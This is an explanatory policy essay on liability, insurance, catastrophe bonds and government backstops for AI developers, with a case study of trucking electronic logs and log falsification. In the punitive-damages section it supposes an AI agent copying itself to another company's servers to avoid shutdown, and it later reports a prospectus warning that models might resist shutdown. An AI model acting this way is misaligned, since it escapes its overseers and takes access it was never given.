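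### Paying for disasters before they happen

Strict liability does little about a disaster that bankrupts the developer or leaves no functioning court to sue in. To address this problem, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for the larger ones nobody could sue over. He would also make developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous AI work and require them to carry liability insurance.

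American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most powerful models, so courts might accept that training them is uncommon. They would find it harder to decide whether the danger remains despite reasonable care, because developers would argue that good testing removes it.

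Punitive damages usually punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would also allow them when the developer was neither malicious nor reckless, if an accident showed that it had risked a much worse one. For example, an AI agent that copied itself to another company's servers to avoid being shut down might cause only modest damage, but the same tendency in a more capable agent could cause a catastrophe.

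#### A worked example

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could make the developer pay anything. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. The same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $20 million accident, for which victims can always collect.

Punitive damages after the smaller accident must be $100 million divided by 0.01, or $10 billion, for the developer to bear the expected cost of the catastrophe. Suppose a test that costs $5 million a year would halve both risks. The table shows how much the test would save the developer each year.

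| Damages after the smaller accident | Expected payment a year | Saved by the test |
|---|---|---|
| $20m compensation only | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| Compensation plus $180m punitive damages | $2m | $1m |
| Compensation plus $10bn punitive damages | $100.2m | $50.1m |

The test is worth $50.1 million a year to society, but the developer would pay for it only if it faced the $10 billion award, which is 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation, the ratio in the middle row, would be constitutional. The Court has sometimes let juries consider harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused, but in 2007 it barred them from punishing a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's largest awards would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge.

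The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $100 billion. Trout's proposed fee for training runs needs a similar estimate, but he would get it from a regular survey of experts rather than from a jury after an accident.

Punitive damages also work poorly if the precautions that prevent small accidents differ from those that prevent catastrophes. A test that halved only the risk of small accidents would save the developer about $50 million a year but be worth only $100,000 to society, while a test that halved only the risk of catastrophe would save the developer nothing. Punitive damages therefore work well only when courts can tell which accidents are true warnings of a catastrophe, and when fixing the cause of such an accident also makes a catastrophe less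 likely.

Finally, a start-up could not pay $10 billion either. Compulsory insurance would help only in states that let insurers cover punitive damages.

### Written duties instead of strict liability

Other lawyers would keep negligence but make its requirements clearer. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), favours negligence because it focuses on the conduct of the people who build and manage a system. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommends that Congress require developers to test for unexpected abilities, including the ability to act as agents, and to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. These duties would be stricter where nobody could contain or repair the harm. It also recommends joint and several liability, so victims could still sue the developer if the deployer were bankrupt.

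Written duties would address developers' complaint that they cannot know in advance how much testing a court will expect. They could also make negligence work better for judgment-proof developers. Their care under that rule depends on whether courts can judge their testing, which is easier when there is a clear duty to run and record a particular test.

But Congress would have to know which tests matter. Under negligence, a developer that has passed every required test has no reason to look for an unlisted danger, even if finding it would cost little. Under strict liability, the developer still has a reason to look, as long as it has money to lose. Statutory duties are therefore most useful for known dangers, such as an agent's ability to hack, and least useful for the unforeseen ones that worry Weil.

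### Who pays for the extra insurance?

The strongest economic objection to strict liability is that its supporters ignore the cost of insurance. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, makes this argument in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), while accepting that strict liability may make AI safer. The institute's blog, the ALI Adviser, summarises the work.

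If an AI system injures a patient, her health insurance may already cover the treatment. If the developer is also liable, its insurance covers the same injury, and customers pay for both policies because the developer passes its premium on to them. Strict liability would increase the number of injuries insured twice, so potential victims could end up worse off if they valued the extra safety less than the extra premiums.

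Geistfeld's objection is a good argument about frequent injuries to people who use AI products and already have insurance. Health insurers can sometimes recover their costs from the defendant, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs. The argument is weaker for bystanders, who may gain from greater safety without paying higher prices for AI. It is weaker still for catastrophes, because many losses in an epidemic or a long blackout would otherwise be uninsured. The objection therefore does not rule out strict liability limited to severe harm, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

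### The industry's case for one national rule

AI companies and their allies argue that a developer cannot easily follow fifty different state laws with a single model. Ball, a policy analyst, argues in a draft federal statute that conflicting state rules on training, testing and release particularly burden start-ups and open-source projects. OpenAI defended its support for the Illinois shield as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, although shields passed state by state could also create a patchwork.

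The argument for uniformity does not require limits on liability. Ball's draft would set national rules for developers but preserve state common law, which includes negligence claims. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development, but keep laws that apply to everyone. Congress could also create uniformity by making every developer strictly liable under one federal rule.

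*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 framework recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. According to The Fulcrum, the framework also asks Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. This concern has some basis, since implant suppliers left their market over lawsuits they nearly always won. But a developer can often make misuse harder, and a complete exemption would benefit a developer that released a model with no safeguards against criminals as much as one that spent heavily on them.

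The exemption would also undermine the administration's later position. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. If Congress stopped victims from suing over criminal misuse, liability law would give developers little reason to prevent some of the most dangerous uses of their models.

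## The market for AI insurance

A law can require AI developers to buy insurance, but it works only if insurers will sell it. So far they have offered the leading developers little cover. OpenAI has reportedly obtained only about $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for less than 1 per cent of the $50 billion accident in the invented example.

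Anthropic described the shortage to investors when it filed to list its shares in October 2026. It warned in its prospectus that criminals could use its models to develop weapons and that models might resist shutdown. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic may not get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

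Businesses that merely use AI are in a different position. Many already have cover for it, although neither they nor their insurers planned it.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries to customers and does not mention AI, so the insurer will probably have to pay. Insurers call this silent cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

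Silent cover helps the injured customer but gives the shop little reason to test its chatbot. The insurer set the premium without asking about AI, so the shop pays the same whether or not it tests, at least until someone makes a claim. For AI accidents, the policy works like the flat-premium insurance that removed the hypothetical developer's reason to spend anything on checks.

Many insurers are preparing to end silent cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms. CG 40 47 excludes both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury, so the shop's insurer would still have to pay for the customer's injuries from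 the fumes.

PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that Verisk's forms underlie roughly 82 per cent of American property and casualty policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states. That total overstates how widely insurers are retreating, because a national insurer files in many states. About 50 insurers filing once in each of those states would produce almost the same total, and CSIS counts more than 60 that have sought AI exclusions. State regulators have reportedly approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

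An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to do so, and a Bloomberg Law article describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurers impose AI exclusions. Some insurers want broader exclusions than Verisk's. W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

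CSIS sees the exclusions mainly as a threat to the adoption of AI, because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. The exclusions have a more mixed effect on safety. A large retailer that has to pay its own AI claims has a stronger reason to test its chatbot than a retailer with silent cover. A small shop that could not pay such claims may carry on as before, and its injured customer may get nothing.

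### What specialist policies pay for

A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. CFC added it to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. CSIS reports that limits in this market reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Policy wording can reduce the cover further. Some policies pay only if a named model was used for the purpose the customer declared. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Since even developers cannot fully explain what large models do, an insurer could try to apply that exclusion to almost any modern chatbot.

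Insurers' growing experience with AI also comes mostly from ordinary losses. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. Insurers can use these cases to learn how often chatbots invent facts, but not how likely a model is to help cause a blackout. The filings came from the part of the market where states supervise policy wording. Insurers often introduce cover for new risks outside that part first, so the filings are probably a more complete record of exclusions than of specialist policies.

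Martin Eling, an insurance economist, makes a similar distinction in a study summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He considers errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses, but thinks failures are much harder to cover if they hit many organisations at once or if nobody can establish who is responsible.

For a start-up with $5 million, a $50 million policy multiplies what victims can collect by eleven. For a leading developer it changes almost nothing. Under strict liability, the invented developer has a 60 per cent chance of having to pay and owns $20 billion, so it spends $88 million a year on checks. If it adds a $50 million policy with a risk-based premium, the extra spending in millions of dollars is

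100 · ln(20,050 / 20,000) ≈ 0.25

The developer would therefore spend about $250,000 more. With a flat premium it would spend nothing extra.

### One model, thousands of claims

Suppose 5,000 clinics use the same model to turn doctors' dictation into notes, and an update makes it drop the word "not" from some allergy warnings. If a fifth of the clinics each face a $1 million claim, their insurers owe $1 billion. Spreading customers across the country protects an insurer against a storm in Florida, but it would not protect against the update, because clinics everywhere use the same model.

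The same model might also draft contracts for law firms and issue refunds for shops. One fault could then lead to claims under several kinds of policy, even if the insurer thought of clinics and law firms as unrelated risks. RAND identifies five ways AI could make losses accumulate across types of insurance. According to AI Central, Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. He was more worried about a widely used model failing and setting off thousands of claims at once.

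A home insurer limits how many houses it covers on one flood plain. An AI insurer could similarly limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but CSIS points out that insurers often do not know which models their customers run. Insurers could start by asking them, but even an insurer whose customers were spread evenly over five models could face claims from a fifth of them at once if one model failed.

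As with a flaw in shared software, raising the clinics' premiums would do little to improve the update, because only the developer can test it before release. Contract terms that limit the developer's liability give it less reason to test the update.

### How underwriters test AI systems

An underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, normally looks at past claims. A new AI system has none, so underwriters often run simulations. Suppose a company wants to insure a chatbot that handles refunds. The underwriter tests it in 10,000 simulated conversations, and it gives 20 wrong refunds that cost an average of $150. If the chatbot has a million real conversations a year, the underwriter can expect about 2,000 mistakes, costing $300,000. If the company halved the error rate, it would save its insurer $150,000 a year and could ask for a discount.

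Pricing insurance from test results works badly for disasters. If a chatbot makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean about 300 mistakes in a million conversations. An insurer can afford to cover 300 wrong refunds, but not 300 errors that could each cause a blackout. The tests must also resemble real use, and the results may no longer apply after the developer updates the model or criminals find a new way to trick it.

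Insurers also examine how a company manages its AI systems. Underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about this before they offer cover, and Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. An obvious question is how closely people supervise a system. In one database that Eling studied, physical harm was more than twice as common among incidents involving systems without human oversight as among those with full supervision. That comparison does not show how much supervision helps, because the unsupervised systems may have been doing more dangerous work.

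The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's insurance market, combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. There is good precedent for insurers writing safety rules, since American fire insurers founded the association that still drafts many of the country's fire codes. AIUC has more reason to be strict than a certifier that only collects fees, but how much more depends on how AIUC and its backers split each loss. Comparing the losses caused by certified agents with those caused by similar uncertified agents would be a useful test of the standard, but the market is too young to offer much evidence.

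Threatening to refuse cover can backfire. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives personal liability cover over safety problems that staff had reported under a voluntary industry agreement. Executives might then fix problems faster, or they might discourage staff from reporting them. Denying cover only to executives who ignored a report would reduce the risk that they discourage reporting.

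#### Who benefits from the warnings

Many warnings about uninsured AI risk come from people who sell or arrange insurance. A July 2026 report by AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, also put silent cover at more than 90 per cent and estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that cover worth billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

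The shortage of insurance is easier to believe than the estimates of damage. Munich Re confirmed its own $50 million limit, and Anthropic doesn't sell insurance, so it has no sales motive to exaggerate the shortage. Anthropic does have another reason to emphasise danger, because warning investors now makes it harder for them to claim later that it misled them. But a company hoping to attract investors also has reason not to invent a gap in its insurance.

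### When insurance would make developers safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks whether frontier developers take too little care for reasons that insurers could address, and whether insurers would have the means and motive to do so. He finds considerable potential for insurers to improve developers' care, mainly outside the areas covered by most earlier work.

Trout takes $20 billion as the most that private insurers could feasibly cover for one company. He says Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay that much themselves, smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more capital. He therefore puts less weight on developers' inability to pay than on four other problems: the race for market share, safety research that also benefits rivals, the damage one firm's accident would do to the whole industry's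 reputation, and overconfident founders. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

The $20 billion threshold is reasonable for studying what insurance can fix, but it understates how often a developer would be unable to pay, because some accidents could cost far more. Trout's question about Altman and Musk appeals to intuition and doesn't provide evidence of how they would act.

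Developers' finances have changed since he wrote, too. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which is so large that it probably includes accounting charges as well as cash spending. It has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion from SpaceXAI. Investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, but much of that value could vanish after a disaster, and victims would compete with other creditors for what was left.

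#### What the insurer needs

Trout expects insurers to work hardest to prevent losses when a few policies are very large. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers that specialise in one industry, or that are owned by their customers, also tend to be better at preventing losses.

Clear, strict liability also matters because, under negligence, an insurer can reduce its payments by helping a customer hide evidence of carelessness, which prevents no accidents. A single insurer for the whole industry would also have a reason to hold back safety improvements. If better testing became normal practice, courts might expect it of every developer, and the insurer would have to pay for those that fell behind. This is a particular problem for Trout's plan, which relies on such an insurer, and it strengthens his case for combining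 the plan with strict liability.

Trout also reviews how well insurers have priced other catastrophes. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Life insurers coped fairly well with the coronavirus pandemic because they had planned for epidemics. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even if they know little about its size, so he wants them to search systematically for new AI threats. However, cyber insurers also stayed profitable by excluding or limiting cover for the worst attacks.

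#### A narrow duty with a high limit

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover failures of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological weapons, which existing policies almost certainly exclude. A power company's customers could therefore benefit from the policy after a blackout, when most ordinary policies would pay nothing.

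He would also ban developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns and that covers only that company. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Doing so could help ensure that victims are paid, but no outsider would have money at stake in judging OpenAI's tests.

A broader duty, such as $100 million of cover for thousands of AI firms, would be much easier to meet. Trout thinks it would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small customers and wait to learn the risks from claims. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. But if a start-up's legal chatbot harms someone, even a modest policy could compensate a victim who would otherwise get nothing.

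### Where private cover runs out

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects the market for cover above about $500 million to fail unless the government intervenes.

At those prices, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The hypothetical developer that spends $88 million on checks has about a 0.5 per cent chance each year of owing damages, so the policy would pay out an average of $1.5 million a year, and the premium would be 12 to 20 times that. Most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty, and better testing would lower the premium only if the insurer could tell that the testing was better.

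The table shows how much more the same developer would spend on checks with different amounts of cover, if insurers charged the expected loss and adjusted the premium for risk.

| Cover on top of $20bn in assets | Extra yearly spending | Yearly risk of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.83% |
| $50m, a large specialist policy | $0.25m | 0.83% |
| $300m, OpenAI's reported cover | $1.5m | 0.82% |
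| $2bn, Trout's proposed minimum | $9.5m | 0.76% |
| $20bn, Trout's limit for private insurance | $69m | 0.42% |

By this measure, even Trout's $2 billion would have a modest effect. He would reply that the calculation leaves out what he values most, an outside institution that studies the danger and can require precautions. It is uncertain whether that institution would know which precautions to require.

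The largest developers could afford the premium. At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026. Finding an insurer to sell the cover is harder. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, but they also need it to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

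Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers join a pool if they don't. The nuclear industry has both kinds of institution. Developers might therefore be able to meet a duty to hold $2 billion of insurance, but only if lawmakers also set up an institution to sell it. Otherwise the law would stop frontier development, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory.

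### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest in return for the risk of losing their investment after a disaster. Such bonds usually cover natural disasters, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, used them for earthquake cover in 2020.

Suppose a mutual of AI developers can pay the first $1 billion of claims from a disaster and wants cover for the next $500 million. Investors put $500 million into a separate account for three years. Each year they receive the account's interest plus $40 million from the mutual. At the end they get back whatever the mutual has not used for claims.

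| Claims from the disaster | Bond pays towards claims | Investors get back |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1bn | $0 | $500m |
| $1.2bn | $200m | $300m |
| $1.5bn | $500m | $0 |
| $50bn | $500m | $0 |

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before anything goes wrong, so victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent. But investors like earthquake bonds partly because earthquakes rarely cause a stock market crash. An AI disaster could wipe out their bond investment and make AI companies' shares fall sharply at the same time, so they would probably want a higher return on AI bonds.

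Deciding when the bond should pay is also difficult. An earthquake bond can base payment on the strength of the earthquake, which instruments record within minutes. Courts might need years to decide whether an AI model caused a blackout. A bond that paid whenever a million homes lost power for two days would pay sooner, but it would also pay when an ordinary storm caused the outage. Reliable records of what AI systems did could make a narrower test workable.

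A fixed price for three years gives the developers no immediate reward for better testing. The contract could reduce the investors' return when the developers do well in an independent audit, but investors would agree to that only if they believed the audit measured the danger.

### A federal backstop

Some industry officials want the government to pay for losses too large for private insurers, an arrangement known as a backstop. CSIS recommends preparing one for AI, but considers a national database of AI incidents more urgent because insurers need the data to price any part of the risk. Private insurers offered affordable cover for nuclear accidents, and for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, only once the government had stepped in.

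A government backstop can also recreate the problem that insurance was meant to solve. The effect depends on the size of loss at which the government starts paying and how much it charges for the cover. In the table, the hypothetical developer is strictly liable, owns $20 billion, and has a 60 per cent chance of having to pay for a $50 billion accident. Where the government pays, victims can collect the full $50 billion.

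| Backstop | Yearly spending on checks | Yearly risk | Government's average yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $88m | 0.83% | $0 |
| Free, for claims above $20bn | $88m | 0.83% | $150m |
| Free, for claims above $5bn | $0 | 2.00% | $540m |
| Risk-based fee, for claims above $20bn | $179m | 0.33% | $60m, equal to the fee |

As with insurance, the developer still has reason to check if the government pays only the damages the developer cannot. But if the government covers all damages above $5 billion, the developer stops checking. Its spending and the yearly risk return to their levels before strict liability, and taxpayers owe an average of $540 million a year.

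A fee that falls as the developer becomes safer would more than double its spending on checks. To set that fee, officials would have to judge each developer's safety, which private insurers have failed to do. Trout hopes prediction markets might one day help, but says they need considerable work. A flat fee would be simpler and would cover the government's losses, but it would leave spending on checks at $88 million.

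Developers may expect the government to rescue them even if Congress promises nothing. That expectation can make them less careful, an effect economists call charity hazard, and it could be strong for companies whose models run much of the economy. A written backstop could reduce the effect by stating that the government will compensate victims but will not save the developer, so shareholders would still lose everything after a large enough accident.

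## Electronic logs in trucks: what compulsory records changed

Compulsory audit trails should help insurers recognise careful firms and help victims prove their claims. American trucking is a large test of whether such records also prevent accidents. In December 2017, most drivers of heavy trucks had to replace paper log books with electronic logging devices. Drivers then obeyed the limits on their hours more often, but accidents do not seem to have fallen.

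### From paper logs to engine data

The United States has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935 because tired drivers are dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) sets out the main limits. A driver may drive for up to 11 hours in a working day of up to 14, and must then take at least 10 hours off.

For decades, drivers wrote down their own hours in a log book. Someone who had driven for 13 hours could write 11. Many had a reason to, because trucking companies, or carriers, often pay by the mile. Some drivers said they could not meet their dispatchers' schedules without breaking the limit on driving hours.

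An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it also records the miles driven and the truck's location. An inspector who stops the truck can read the log. But drivers still have to enter what they do while the truck is parked, so a driver who spends three hours loading cargo can record the time as rest.

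Congress ordered the switch to electronic logs in 2012. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, set the technical standards in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). The rule covered drivers who already had to keep records of their hours. It took effect on 18 December 2017, and penalties became stricter on 1 April 2018. Trucks with pre-2000 engines are exempt, and Congress repeatedly gave livestock haulers temporary waivers. Fleets that already used an older type of recorder could keep it until December 2019, according to FreightWaves' *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates* (2019).

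The limits on hours stayed the same, so the mandate comes close to testing the effect of compulsory records alone. The government predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Truck crashes killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the government expected the devices to prevent only about one death in 180.

### Better compliance, but no fewer accidents

Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before they had to, while small carriers mostly waited. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, 2021) therefore compared small carriers with eight large ones, as summarised in the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and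 September 2018. Any increase in crashes caused by bad weather or heavier traffic should have appeared among the large carriers too.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article by the three researchers, describes an earlier version of the work. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation of the hours rule, such as a false log, in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators. This fell to 8.0 per cent in the first months of the mandate and 6.0 per cent once penalties became stricter. The published study likewise found 43 per cent fewer hours violations among carriers with a single truck.

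Other kinds of violation became more common. The table compares average weekly numbers in roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

| Carrier | Change in unsafe-driving violations | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, possibly due to chance |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. The published estimate for single-truck carriers is a 26 per cent increase, well below the raw figure in the table, so some of the raw increase probably had other causes.

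The accident figures are harder to interpret because small carriers may have driven more miles in 2018, which would have led to more accidents even if each driver was just as careful. Scott, Balthrop and Miller controlled for the total volume of freight and for newly registered carriers, and still found no improvement at small carriers relative to large ones. But the freight index covers the whole market, so it would not show a shift from large carriers to small ones. The evidence that accidents did not fall noticeably is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rose.

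Balthrop went further in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, saying that the increase in speeding and other unsafe driving had likely caused more accidents. The study covers less than nine months after the mandate, which is too short to show whether drivers and carriers later adjusted, and far too short to detect a fall in deaths as small as the government predicted.

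The government, too, cannot confirm whether the mandate has made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

### How obeying one rule can lead to breaking another

Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and averages 60 miles an hour. With a paper log, he could drive for 12.5 hours, write down 11, and cover 750 miles. With an electronic log, he has to stop after 11 hours and 660 miles, so he earns $54 less a day. To cover 750 miles within the limit, he would have to average about 68 miles an hour.

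Delays make the pressure worse because waiting counts toward a driver's 14-hour working day. If a warehouse takes five hours to load his truck, he has nine hours left to drive. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that such delays cost drivers $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, and notes that they encourage speeding.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller call this "offense displacement", a shift from an offence the device monitors to one it does not. In the spending model, the logs raised a driver's chance of being penalised for driving long hours but not for speeding. A law that made AI developers record how many safety tests they ran could similarly lead them to run more easy tests and fewer difficult ones.

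Whether the trade-off makes roads more dangerous depends on how much harm tiredness causes. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found that fatigue has a fairly limited link to fatal truck accidents and unsafe driving has a much stronger one. The Congressional Research Service is less certain, because investigators have no equivalent of a blood-alcohol test for tiredness and so probably record it too rarely. One estimate is that up to 20 per cent of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but a National Academies panel concluded that the evidence could not support any reliable figure.

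Hours at work also do not show how tired a driver is. In 2014, a truck driver hit a limousine bus in New Jersey, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four others. Before starting his shift, he had driven 12 hours in his own vehicle from Georgia to Delaware. An electronic log in the truck would not have included that journey.

*Don't turn back the ELD clock* (Heller, 2026) describes the devices mainly as compliance tools and credits the hours rules with the safety benefits. Defenders of the devices can therefore argue that nobody should expect a log to make driving safer by itself. Even so, better compliance should have produced some of those benefits, unless riskier driving cancelled them out. More flexible hours could reduce the pressure on small carriers, as the three researchers suggest, and paying drivers for the time they spend waiting would also help. Regulators could also record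 more of what matters, such as speed, which European tachographs record along with working hours.

### False logs

Electronic logs are harder to falsify than paper ones, but some carriers have done it. One night in December 2022, a truck travelling at 65 to 70 miles an hour hit a much slower bus near Williamsburg, Virginia. The truck driver never braked, and three people on the bus died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, concluded in *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* that he was exhausted from driving too long. His employer, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for fictitious drivers in its logging system, which presumably let real drivers continue under an invented name after using up their permitted hours.

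Triton could easily falsify its logs, which made them a poor audit trail. The NTSB recommended that every logging system also keep a record of its own use, with the date, time and editor of changes such as new logins and additions to the list of drivers. Without that record, an inspector may see a log that looks legal and have no way to find out who created it.

Some makers of the devices seem to have sold log falsification as a service. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (May 2026) reported sworn statements from drivers at a 200-truck company that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours. In November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 devices from its approved list. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* reports that officials had found that carriers could call a support line to erase driving time, and that some systems sent false logs during an inspection. Other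 logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, to make a long drive look short. FMCSA told drivers with the banned devices that they could go back to paper logs until they found a replacement.

Because of this kind of fraud, recorded violations probably fell more than illegal driving did. But fraud is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Drivers who could easily fake their new logs would have had no new reason to speed, so the rise in unsafe driving suggests that many drivers did lose driving time.

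American makers certify their own devices, which FMCSA says has made it easy to register bad ones. Canada requires outside bodies to test each device, according to Transport Canada's *Questions and Answers on Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)*. The carriers that buy the devices may want lenient ones, so a maker that certifies its own devices has much the same conflict of interest as a certifier that competes for developers' fees. An outside test could catch a device that accepts a speed of 130 miles an hour, but it would do less to stop support staff from editing logs afterwards. A record of every change would help with that.

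### Recorders that did reduce accidents

Monitoring drivers can work better when it records how they drive. In *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, Wouters and Bos (2000) studied 840 vehicles, 270 of which had a recorder. They matched each fleet that used recorders with at least one similar fleet that did not. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years, or roughly six a year for every ten vehicles.

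Wouters and Bos estimate that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20 per cent on average, though the effect varied with the type of transport and the fleet's earlier safety record. Only one fleet knew what its accident damage had cost, and *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* reports that it also improved by that measure.

The trial was meant to influence drivers by confronting them with their own driving. A driver who sped to make up for a late start could therefore expect the recorder to show the speeding, while an hours log would show only that he had finished on time.

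Firms that agree to join a trial may also be unusually willing to act on what they learn, while a firm that installs a recorder only because the law requires it may never look at the data. *The impact of driver monitoring with vehicle data recorders on accident occurrence*, a report on the same trial in Belgium and the Netherlands, called for further research on how best to give drivers feedback and how to make the effect last. The European Commission reports significant falls in crashes among users of an Icelandic system that compares a vehicle's speed with the posted limit, but the 70 companies using it may have cared more about safety than most.

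Flight recorders mainly serve another purpose, helping investigators find the cause of an accident so that other airlines and manufacturers can address it. Large airliners carry one recorder for data such as speed and altitude and another for cockpit sound. In 1978, an airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The cockpit recording helped show that the captain had not responded properly to the crew's comments about fuel. Airlines later trained crews to speak up more clearly and captains to listen.

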